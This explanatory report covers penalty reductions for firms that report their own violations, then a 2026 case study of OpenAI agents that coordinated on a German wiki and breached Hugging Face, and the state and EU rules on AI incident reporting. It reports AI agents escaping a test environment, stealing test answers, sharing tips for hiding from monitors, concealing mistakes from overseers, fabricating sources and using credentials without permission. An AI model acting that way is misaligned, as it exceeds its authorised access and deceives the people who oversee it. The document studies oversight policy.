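Investigating its own operations can also expose a firm to penalties. In a case that Pfaff and Sanchirico describe, the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the emissions, and the state, which would never have known about them without the review, sought more than $1 million in fines.

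Pfaff and Sanchirico explain why firms audit themselves too little. An audit creates documents and gives employees something to leak, which makes the supervisor more likely to find any problem the firm leaves unfixed. In one of their examples, the chance of detection is 30% for a firm that has investigated and 15% for one that hasn't.

Suppose a factory is causing $3 million of harm in a way it doesn't yet understand. An audit would cost $500,000 and the repair $2 million, so society gains if the factory does both. The penalty is $10 million. Offering to charge reporters slightly less than $3 million would not get the problem reported, even though a factory that has found it expects to lose $3 million by staying silent and leaving it unfixed. A factory that never looks expects to lose only $1.5 million, which is less than the $2.5 million it would spend on the audit and repair, so it doesn't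 look and has nothing to report.

The supervisor can correct this by making it more expensive for firms not to look for problems. If it raises the ordinary penalty to $20 million and charges $3 million for problems that firms disclose, a factory that never looks also expects to lose $3 million, so the audit and repair are now cheaper than not looking.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest basing the fine on how the supervisor found the violation. In their example, the supervisor finds a revealing document at 70% of the detected firms that had investigated themselves and 20% of those that hadn't. The fine for $3 million of harm could then be $4 million with such a document and $24 million without one. Allowing for the chance of detection, both kinds of firm would expect to pay $3 million, so investigating would no longer raise a firm's expected fine. (The article prints the lower fine as one-third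 of the harm, but its equations require one and a third.) This approach would reward firms for writing things down, whereas the lawyers in the cyberattack interviews saw a written report mainly as a danger. A supervisor would have to watch for firms that wrote a token audit to qualify for the lower fine.

The third proposal adds a penalty for problems that a firm would have fixed if it had known about them. Criminal law, by contrast, usually treats a firm more harshly if it knew about the problem.

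### The EPA's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for self-reported violations under its Audit Policy since 1995. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, give the conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | The firm found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system |
| Voluntary discovery | The firm didn't find it through monitoring that the law already required |
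| Prompt disclosure | The firm tells the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery |
| Independent disclosure | The firm reports before a regulator would probably have found the violation itself or heard of it from others |
| Repair | The firm corrects the violation, in most cases within 60 days |
| Prevention | The firm takes steps to stop it happening again |
| Cooperation | The firm cooperates with the EPA |

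The reduction applies to the "gravity" part of the penalty, which reflects how serious the violation was. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the EPA waives this part entirely for firms that meet every condition, and reduces it by 75% for firms that meet all but systematic discovery. The EPA can still charge a firm for the money it saved by not complying.

Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by not installing a filter, and the part of the penalty based on the violation's gravity would be $800,000. If an inspector notices the missing filter, the factory pays $1 million. If the factory finds the problem through a systematic audit and reports it, it pays $200,000. If it finds the problem by chance and reports it, it pays $400,000. Because the EPA takes back the savings, it can waive this much without making violations profitable. But a firm that reports after an audit is roughly as well off as if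 it had complied, so the policy relies on its exclusions to stop firms from postponing compliance until an inspection seems likely.

The EPA gives no reduction for violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. It also excludes breaches of orders and settlements, and violations similar to others at the same facility in the past several years. FAA inspectors, by contrast, sometimes accepted the same disclosure from an airline repeatedly. The EPA also gives qualifying firms a loose assurance that it won't refer their cases for criminal prosecution.

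The EPA originally gave firms 10 days to disclose a violation and now gives them 21. At a newly acquired facility, the 21 days start when the buyer discovers the violation, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*. The revised policy also lets the EPA reduce penalties at one of a company's facilities while another is under investigation. The EPA offers tailored terms to new owners who want a "clean start" and to businesses with 100 or fewer employees.

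A firm can easily predict the size of the reduction, but when it discloses a violation it may not know whether it will get it. For violations outside the main chemical-reporting law, the online disclosure system automatically sends only an acknowledgement. According to the National Law Review, the EPA then decides whether the firm qualifies if and when it considers enforcement.

### What gets firms to report

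Firms mostly report themselves when they think somebody is about to catch them. Toffel and Short (2007) review the evidence in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, an early draft of their study. In separate research, they had found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them, or targeted them with a "compliance incentive program". Stretesky and Gabriel compared companies that disclosed Clean Air Act violations with companies whose violations regulators had discovered, and found that the disclosers were more likely to be in industries and regions with many inspections.

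The compliance incentive programmes combine an offer with a threat. For example, the EPA wrote to small steel mills encouraging them to report violations before it and the states began inspecting such mills more often. The letter raised the mills' estimate of p in the first section's inequality without the EPA having to inspect any of them first. The threat would lose its effect if the inspections never came.

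Without such a threat, the chance of detection can be very low. In 2005 the EPA inspected or evaluated about 21,000 of the 1.1 million facilities it regulated, or about 2%. State agencies made further inspections, and the EPA probably visited the riskiest facilities more often. But a facility that estimated its chance of detection at 2% would need a penalty reduction of more than 98% to make reporting worthwhile. About 1,500 facilities disclosed violations that year.

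### Whether they comply better afterwards

A firm that reports one violation may have started to police itself properly, or it may be trying to distract the supervisor from something worse. EPA staff disagreed about which was more likely. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag", and one inspector said that a facility with one mistake probably had others. Another inspector said she would be less suspicious of a firm that came forward.

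Toffel and Short tested this with facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They matched each facility that disclosed a violation with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. Of the 19,986 facilities in the matched sample, 688 had disclosed a violation. The main outcome was the number of abnormal releases of toxic chemicals each year, such as those from ruptured tanks, which regular audits might prevent.

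| Change after disclosure, compared with similar facilities | All disclosers | Clean record | Past violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal toxic releases | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |
| Inspections | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |

The fall in releases was about 0.35 a year per facility, from an average of 1.7. A "clean record" meant no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before it. Facilities with past violations had 7% fewer releases after disclosing, but this could easily be chance. The evidence that the change in releases differed between the two groups is weak (p = 0.06), so these results don't establish that self-policing does nothing for firms with bad records.

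The published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011), also concludes that disclosers improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. The evidence on releases is more convincing than the evidence on compliance. Inspectors visited disclosers less often, and a facility with fewer inspections will usually have fewer recorded violations even if its compliance hasn't changed. Abnormal releases don't depend on inspections in the same way, although the facilities report those figures themselves.

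Matching also can't rule out that something else caused both the disclosure and the improvement. For example, a new plant manager might report an old violation and also replace the old tanks. The disclosure would then be a good sign about the facility, but the Audit Policy might have had little to do with the improvement. A supervisor could still use the disclosure to help decide where to send inspectors.

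The fall in inspections is a reward in addition to the lower penalty, though the EPA never promised it. One of the fears that keep firms silent is that confessing will bring more scrutiny, but firms with clean records got less after they confessed. Firms with bad records got no such reduction, so the incentive to confess may be weakest for the firms with the most violations to report.

### Small confessions

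The main objection to these policies is that firms confess to minor violations and don't report serious ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico predicted this, reasoning that a firm might hope that paying a small fine would make the EPA less likely to look for its worst problems. They later examined cases filed under the Audit Policy and found that the violations firms disclosed were minor compared with those the EPA's own audits uncovered. Toffel and Short cite that 2004 study as suggesting that firms don't report significant violations because the policy is a "bad deal" for them.

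About 55% of the violations that firms have disclosed fall under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, according to the National Law Review. This law requires firms to report the toxic chemicals they store and release, so many of the disclosures probably concern missing or late paperwork. But Toffel and Short note that firms have also admitted to sending hazardous waste to unauthorised sites and failing to install air pollution controls.

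The comparison with the EPA's own audits is a little unfair to the policy. The EPA presumably looks for serious violations first, and the policy excludes the most harmful ones, so firms can't be expected to report those under it. The evidence shows that firms report few serious violations under the policy, but it can't show whether they are hiding others that would qualify.

Missing paperwork can also matter a great deal to a supervisor. A factory that never reported its chemicals may have harmed nobody, but the EPA and the local fire service didn't know what was in the building. Much the same is true of a bank that leaves an AI system off a list its examiner asked for. For a supervisor that mainly wants to know what firms are doing, a policy that brings in missing reports is more useful than the word "trivial" suggests.

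### The Justice Department and the CFTC

Federal prosecutors offer a bigger reward, because they can decide not to charge a company at all. In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division revised its Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy. The division now promises not to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its crime, cooperates fully and fixes the cause, provided there are no aggravating circumstances, such as very serious harm or a recent similar offence. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. In March 2026 the department adopted a similar policy for nearly all its corporate criminal cases.

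A company that reports in good faith but narrowly misses the conditions can get up to 75% off the low end of the fine range. A company that doesn't report, but cooperates once prosecutors find out, can get up to 50% off. The second discount makes silence more attractive. If the fine would otherwise be $20 million, then with the maximum discounts the first company pays $5 million and the second pays $10 million if caught. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the chance of detection is above 50%. Without the discount for cooperation, the threshold would be 25%. Reporting is a much easier choice for a company that is confident it will meet the conditions and avoid prosecution altogether.

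The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and swaps markets, took a different approach in a February 2025 advisory. The CFTC grades how well a firm reported and how well it cooperated, and a table converts the two grades into a reduction in the civil penalty, up to 55%. Firms can see in advance what each grade is worth, but they have to guess which grade they will get. Even with the largest reduction, reporting lowers a firm's expected penalty only if the firm puts its chance of detection above 45%. That threshold is higher if the firm could stay silent and still earn credit by cooperating later.

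Neither the Criminal Division's 2025 policy nor the CFTC's advisory has a separate discount for AI misuse. A trading firm that reported using AI to manipulate a market would get the same terms as if its traders had done it by hand. Prosecutors judge a company's compliance programme using separate Justice Department guidance, which since September 2024 has included questions about how the company manages the risks of the AI it uses. Weak controls could therefore count against a company that has committed a crime, but a company that has broken no law doesn't benefit from admitting that its controls are weak.

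### What a firm could confess about AI

Reducing penalties for firms that report themselves works best when a firm has a clear offence to report, expects a real chance of being caught, and can predict the reduction. A bank may meet all three conditions if it finds that its lending model has illegally rejected applicants because of their ethnicity. Fair lending law defines the offence, an examiner could find the pattern in the loan files, and a supervisor could publish the reduction in advance.

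Ordinary AI use doesn't meet the last condition. A bank that drafts credit memos with a language model usually breaks no law, so it faces no penalty for a supervisor to reduce. Nor does an AI developer that finds worrying but lawful behaviour while testing a model that only its own staff use. Few outsiders could discover that behaviour, and the developer wouldn't earn a penalty reduction by reporting it.

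If the law required firms to report such things, failing to report would be an offence, but firms that reported on time would earn no credit. The EPA excludes violations from its penalty reductions if firms find them through monitoring the law already requires, and the Justice Department doesn't treat a disclosure as voluntary if the company already had to make it. Credit could still encourage firms to file overdue reports, as the EPA's waiver for toxic chemical studies did. A supervisor of AI developers could reduce the penalty for late incident reports, as long as reporting late always cost more than reporting on time.

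## OpenAI's undisclosed wiki incident of 2026

In the spring of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI took over a nearly abandoned German website and used it to message each other. OpenAI acknowledged this only in September, after outside researchers had published the evidence. US law probably didn't require the company to tell anyone, and it is doubtful that EU law did.

### Six weeks of posts

DSEwiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had apparently given its AI agents timed exercises in looking up information on the web, and they were supposed to read websites but not write on them. The agents instead posted roughly 17,000 messages on DSEwiki under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers and tips,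 and about 1,000 more on other sites.

The researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The dates below come from their findings and from a longer timeline in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| May 24 | Agents first post on DSEwiki |
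| June | A moderator notices and starts deleting pages, and the agents create backups |
| June 21 | Visits from OpenAI's own network begin |
| June 22 | The posting stops |
| July 9–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the breach that omits the wiki |
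| August 31 | OpenAI answers a letter from members of Congress without mentioning the wiki |
| September 4 | The researchers and Reuters publish |
| September 5 | OpenAI confirms the incident |

### Who knew, and when

The visits on June 21 came from OpenAI's San Francisco network, and the visitors browsed the site as a person would. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. This is likely, because about 98.5% of the edits had come from Microsoft's cloud service, so the visitors were probably not more agents. But the exercise could have ended that day anyway, and the visits don't show who was browsing or whether they told their managers.

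*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' accusation was about executives. In its public statement, OpenAI also didn't say when it had learned of the incident.

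According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters also reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. They could have known for weeks by September 4 and still have learned of it long after June 21. An engineer may have stopped the agents in June and considered the matter closed before the leaders heard about it.

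After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. OpenAI's reply left out the wiki incident, and Mowshowitz calls the reply a cover-up. It is potentially the most damaging evidence because OpenAI had been asked. If the company's leaders already knew about the wiki, the omission is hard to see as an oversight. However, whoever drafted the reply may not have known, like the paralegal who left the dragging out of Cruise's crash report.

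There is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew about the incident in June, and the company certainly stayed silent until September. The claim that executives deliberately hid it rests on unnamed sources. Internal messages from Boeing and Cruise eventually showed what their employees had known, but no such messages from OpenAI are public.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents built on two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, escaped the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). *Deviant Machines* reports that some 700 agents joined the attack. About 1,200 communicated through a shared message board, which received over 70,000 messages in five days.

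Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it five days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. OpenAI therefore had little chance of keeping the breach secret, so p in the first section's inequality was already close to 100%. DSEwiki had only volunteer moderators, who could delete pages, and no security team to investigate the source. OpenAI could more reasonably expect that nobody would trace those posts, although the site's public edit history left a risk that someone would.

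After the breach, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. OpenAI set the terms. The investigators had a few days in its offices, and the review covered roughly the week of the breach, according to Nolan. Even on Mowshowitz's timeline, which starts the review period on June 26, the wiki posts had stopped four days before the period began, so the review did not cover them.

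Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who discovered the posts, doubts that the Hugging Face hack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed them. This is possible, since the agents in both cases used a message board to help each other cheat on a test. But some people at OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki more than two weeks before the attack. Disclosure would have helped only if outsiders had pushed OpenAI to add safeguards quickly, or had suggested some that its staff had missed.

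### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI said that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question". Misalignment here means that an AI system does something its developers didn't intend. The company normally described such behaviour in research publications, including the documents it releases with new models. It treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident because the agents had compromised OpenAI's and Hugging Face's security. It considered the wiki incident similar to misalignment it had already described, and said that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases.

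This explains why OpenAI didn't treat the wiki as a security incident, but not why it didn't publish the case as research. A swarm of agents that organised itself on a public website would have interested other researchers. OpenAI had published related findings about its coding agents without disclosing that its agents had taken over a website.

The claim that no standard existed is partly right. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. But neither clearly covers misalignment that causes no serious harm. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which compares AI companies' safety practices, found no information about an OpenAI framework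 for reporting serious incidents.

OpenAI's critics mostly accept that the law has a gap. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that current US transparency laws wouldn't cover these events and that lawmakers should expand them. He and Mowshowitz object to letting the company decide whether to disclose. OpenAI could have volunteered the information without a legal duty to report it, but it had reasons not to. It was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face and was about to release Astra, a model its own researchers had warned was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

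### Silence, partial disclosure and a narrow definition

OpenAI's conduct towards the public fits the first two of the four forms of underreporting described in the first section. It fits the first because OpenAI said nothing for more than two months and then published a technical report on one incident without mentioning the other. In the second form, a firm decides that its facts fall outside the category it has to report. OpenAI's conduct fits this too, because "research" and "security" were its own categories and it chose which one the wiki belonged in.

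There is less evidence that OpenAI avoided looking for problems. The review covered a limited range of dates, which kept its outside investigators from finding the wiki, but OpenAI may have chosen those dates simply because they surrounded the breach. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage.

No public evidence suggests that OpenAI avoided written records, the fourth form of concealment. Doing so would have been of little use here, because the agents left a detailed record on a website that OpenAI didn't control. When an incident happens on a company's own servers, outsiders depend on the records the company keeps. Fifteen states have demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face breach be preserved.

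None of this shows that OpenAI underreported to a supervisor. Whether it did depends on what it was required to report and what it told the authorities in private.

### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident. Only California's law applied in 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of 2027 and allow 72 hours for a report, compared with California's 15 days, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

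The definition has four categories, and an incident has to fit only one of them.

| Category | Hugging Face breach | Wiki incident |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this causes death or injury | No | No |
| Harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No | No |
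| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No known injury | No known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear | Doubtful |

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is harmed, and an incident has to satisfy every part of it. Arnold and Llerena went through the parts for Hugging Face:

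- **Deception.** The agents bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, which might count. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and it was not publicly known in July whether they had tried to hide this.
- **Outside a test designed to provoke it.** OpenAI was testing hacking skills, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it hadn't designed the test to see whether agents would attack a real company. This part is arguably met.
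- **Increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest part to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody, caused limited financial harm and was far removed from a disaster on the scale the law describes.

The case for reporting the wiki may be stronger than the case for reporting Hugging Face on the first two parts. According to the researchers, the agents shared tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors, and the task was an ordinary web search. But some of the people they evaded were the wiki's moderators, and the law covers only deception of the developer. The third part is harder to meet for the wiki. The agents' behaviour was mostly aimed at scoring well on a quiz, though thousands of agents cooperating against their instructions might be a warning of something worse.

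Under the third part, a developer may also have to investigate an incident thoroughly to know whether it demonstrates a higher risk of catastrophe, and an authority can't judge this for itself without the report. The developer therefore makes the first decision alone, as employers do under New York City's hiring law.

California officials have said that the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the reporting threshold in the state's AI safety law, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. No official finding on the wiki incident has been published, but if the breach fell short, the wiki incident probably did too. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no such incident had clearly met the standard. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before he signed the law, and State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, says the veto was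 a mistake, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

Other US laws don't fill the gap. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data are exposed, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Neither rule clearly applies to a wiki of quiz answers. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that misrepresented the safety of its AI, but this wouldn't create a duty to report incidents.

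### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the outcome must be one of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
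- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face breach doesn't clearly fit any of them. But the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious breach after becoming aware of it. The guidelines aren't binding, and Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

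The wiki incident is a weaker case. The code allows 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. The moderators spent time deleting thousands of unwanted pages, but that would be hard to call serious harm to property.

A developer might also argue that Article 55 doesn't apply to unreleased models, because its duties begin when a company places a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach had never been released. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly said whether this argument also covers the wiki agents.

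OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but accounts conflict on whether it reported the wiki incident. Asked about the wiki on September 7, a Commission spokesman said, "We have indeed received an incident report" (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). Reuters interpreted this as a report about the wiki (*OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). Eleven days later, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The spokesman's quote doesn't identify the incident, so some of the confusion may come from OpenAI's earlier report on the Hugging Face breach.

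The Commission also wouldn't say when the report arrived. If OpenAI filed it in June or July, the company kept the incident from the public but not from its supervisor. If OpenAI filed it after September 4, the supervisor first learned of the incident from the researchers. Reports under the code go to the authorities, not the public, so OpenAI's public silence doesn't show when it filed.

OpenAI had little to fear from the AI Office in June. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August, when it could begin imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reporting was also meant to be fairly safe, since the Commission doesn't consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

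By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requests for information about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. It had judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), and no finding against either company has followed. But the Commission can fine a developer for answering such a request with incomplete information, whereas OpenAI could leave the wiki out of its August report without breaking such a rule.

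### OpenAI's new reporting framework

On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six reports. The reports cover "unexpected or concerning model behavior", according to OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework applies to training, evaluation and deployment, even when no harm results. It is much broader than the state laws and would cover an incident like the wiki one. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), staff also got a new process for reporting problems internally.

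Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes the first six reports:

| What the model did | How often |
|---|---|
| An unreleased version of Astra left itself notes not to be subservient to humans | 27 times in a training run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes to conceal mistakes from the person overseeing it | "Many" times |
| A model used exposed credentials without permission, failed to find the earnings data it wanted, and invented some | One case described |
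| A model worked out an answer itself and fabricated a web source for it | Several times, the first in October 2025 |
| Agents used an internal software repository as a message board | No figure given |
| Agents told to use only local files uploaded files to public websites to share them | No figure given |

The reports contain information that a supervisor would be unlikely to get through the state laws, because none of these cases injured anyone. Some of the reports are embarrassing, so OpenAI didn't publish only good news. But such information can take a long time to come out, as with the fabricated source, where the earliest example was 11 months old.

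OpenAI decides what counts as concerning and what to publish. The framework is voluntary, so the company can withhold a case without breaking a law. No outside authority checks whether the six reports are typical or complete. OpenAI concedes that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and hopes to develop a common standard with other developers and regulators.

A public commitment still makes silence riskier. If a journalist finds a case that the company knew about but didn't report, OpenAI can no longer say that it had no process for reporting such cases. It might also face a claim that it misled the public about its safety practices. That threat is weaker than a fine for failing to report, and OpenAI could reduce it by defining reportable cases narrowly.

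### What other companies disclosed

Anthropic has itself disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking exercises. It had told the models they had no internet access. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed. Anthropic's first scan had missed one of the four incidents.

According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and sent the notice to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

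There have almost certainly been more incidents than are publicly known. Within days of the first report on DSEwiki, independent researchers had found 12 more websites that agents apparently built by OpenAI had used, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more. Later that month, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI said that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that the company couldn't confirm an attempt to exploit security flaws. OpenAI filed no formal incident report with the AI Office, according to Euractiv.

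Government testing also found cases that developers hadn't reported. In July, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models access to the internet and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. These runs can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the institute chose the tasks and conditions.

Outsiders are also more likely to find incidents that leave public, identifiable traces. About half of the accounts on DSEwiki had names that referred to OpenAI, and the site kept a public history of every edit. The researchers would have had much more trouble finding agents that used random names on a site that deleted its records. They could not have found the agents that used OpenAI's internal repository as a message board, because only OpenAI could see it.

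## Frontier developers' reports on their internal use of AI

Researchers could trace OpenAI's agents because the agents had posted on public websites. Internal use, in which a frontier developer uses its own models for its own work, rarely leaves such traces. Customers, journalists and independent testers publish what they find about a released model, but outsiders may not know that a model exists if only the developer's staff use it.

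Developers tend to use their strongest models in-house first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

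Inside the company, these models write code, run experiments and generate training data for their successors. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since rivals could use them too. Outsiders would then see even less of the most capable models.

### What a developer could lose

Describing internal use of AI can expose research secrets. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that a rival could infer a developer's strategy from how it divides its computing power, or learn of a new model long before its release. News that one developer has moved much of its computing power to internal research could also push others to do the same, so some secrecy may benefit the public.

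A developer may also have promised to take extra precautions once its models reach a certain level of capability. Reporting more precisely what the models can do makes it harder to argue that they haven't reached that level. If the developer reveals that its models work for days with little human review, the public or regulators may press it to slow down.

Confidential reporting can keep developers' research secrets from rivals, but it does little to protect them from pressure to slow down, because that pressure may come from the supervisor. Charnock and colleagues concede this but argue that developers still gain by identifying dangerous uses early. That gives developers a reason to look for problems, but not to report them.

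Some incentives favour disclosure. A developer that wants investors may be glad to advertise how much its models speed up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors. Evidence of rapid progress supports his argument, which gave him another reason to disclose it.

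### What developers must report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical wording on internal use. Both require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. In the EU, developers that have signed the code of practice describe internal use in a report on each model.

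| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Content | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Substantially the same | How the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop or test other models |
| Frequency | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | When the model goes on the market, with later updates |
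| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, takes effect at the same time as New York's.

California exempts the summaries from its public records law, and the EU's AI Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets. Developers may also redact their public documents. The laws therefore address the fear of leaks fairly well, but California's fine is small. If a developer expected an honest summary to cost it $10 million because the state might respond with stricter rules, a $1 million fine wouldn't change its decision, even if it were certain to be caught. Under the EU's rules, a company with €20 billion in turnover could face a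 fine of €600 million. If an honest report would cost that company €10 million, it would expect to lose less by reporting honestly once it put the chance of detection above about 1.7%.

An employee is probably the person most likely to expose a misleading summary. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, California protects employees who report violations of the law to the authorities. Employees who assess or manage risk get special protection if they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger.

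### Undefined terms

California requires developers to summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but sets no minimum for the assessment or the summary. A developer must describe its approach to this risk in its framework, so it can't ignore the subject. It can still promise a modest assessment, carry it out and report the result in a page.

Developers must also review their safeguards when they decide whether to use a model "extensively internally". If 50 researchers test a new model for a month and leave thousands of copies running experiments every night, only a small share of the staff is using the model, but it may take up a large share of the company's computing power. The developer can choose which measure to use when deciding whether this use is extensive.

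Researchers define "internal use" differently. Some apply the term only to systems that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues also include public models that do sensitive work such as AI research. Delaney and colleagues include a public model if staff have a version with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Under the narrowest definition, a developer's report on internal use could omit a public model that wrote most of the developer's training code.

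A developer could also describe the risk accurately without revealing how fast its research is moving. California defines catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and financial damage, so a developer might conclude that the risk is low and not mention that AI has doubled the pace of its research. The EU code is better here because it lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that developers must assess.

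Two exclusions could matter more than any of these terms. California requires the summaries only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a standalone company that kept all its models in-house and sold nothing could use AI internally more than any other developer and still not have to submit a summary. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research and development before placing them on the market.

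### Anthropic's August report

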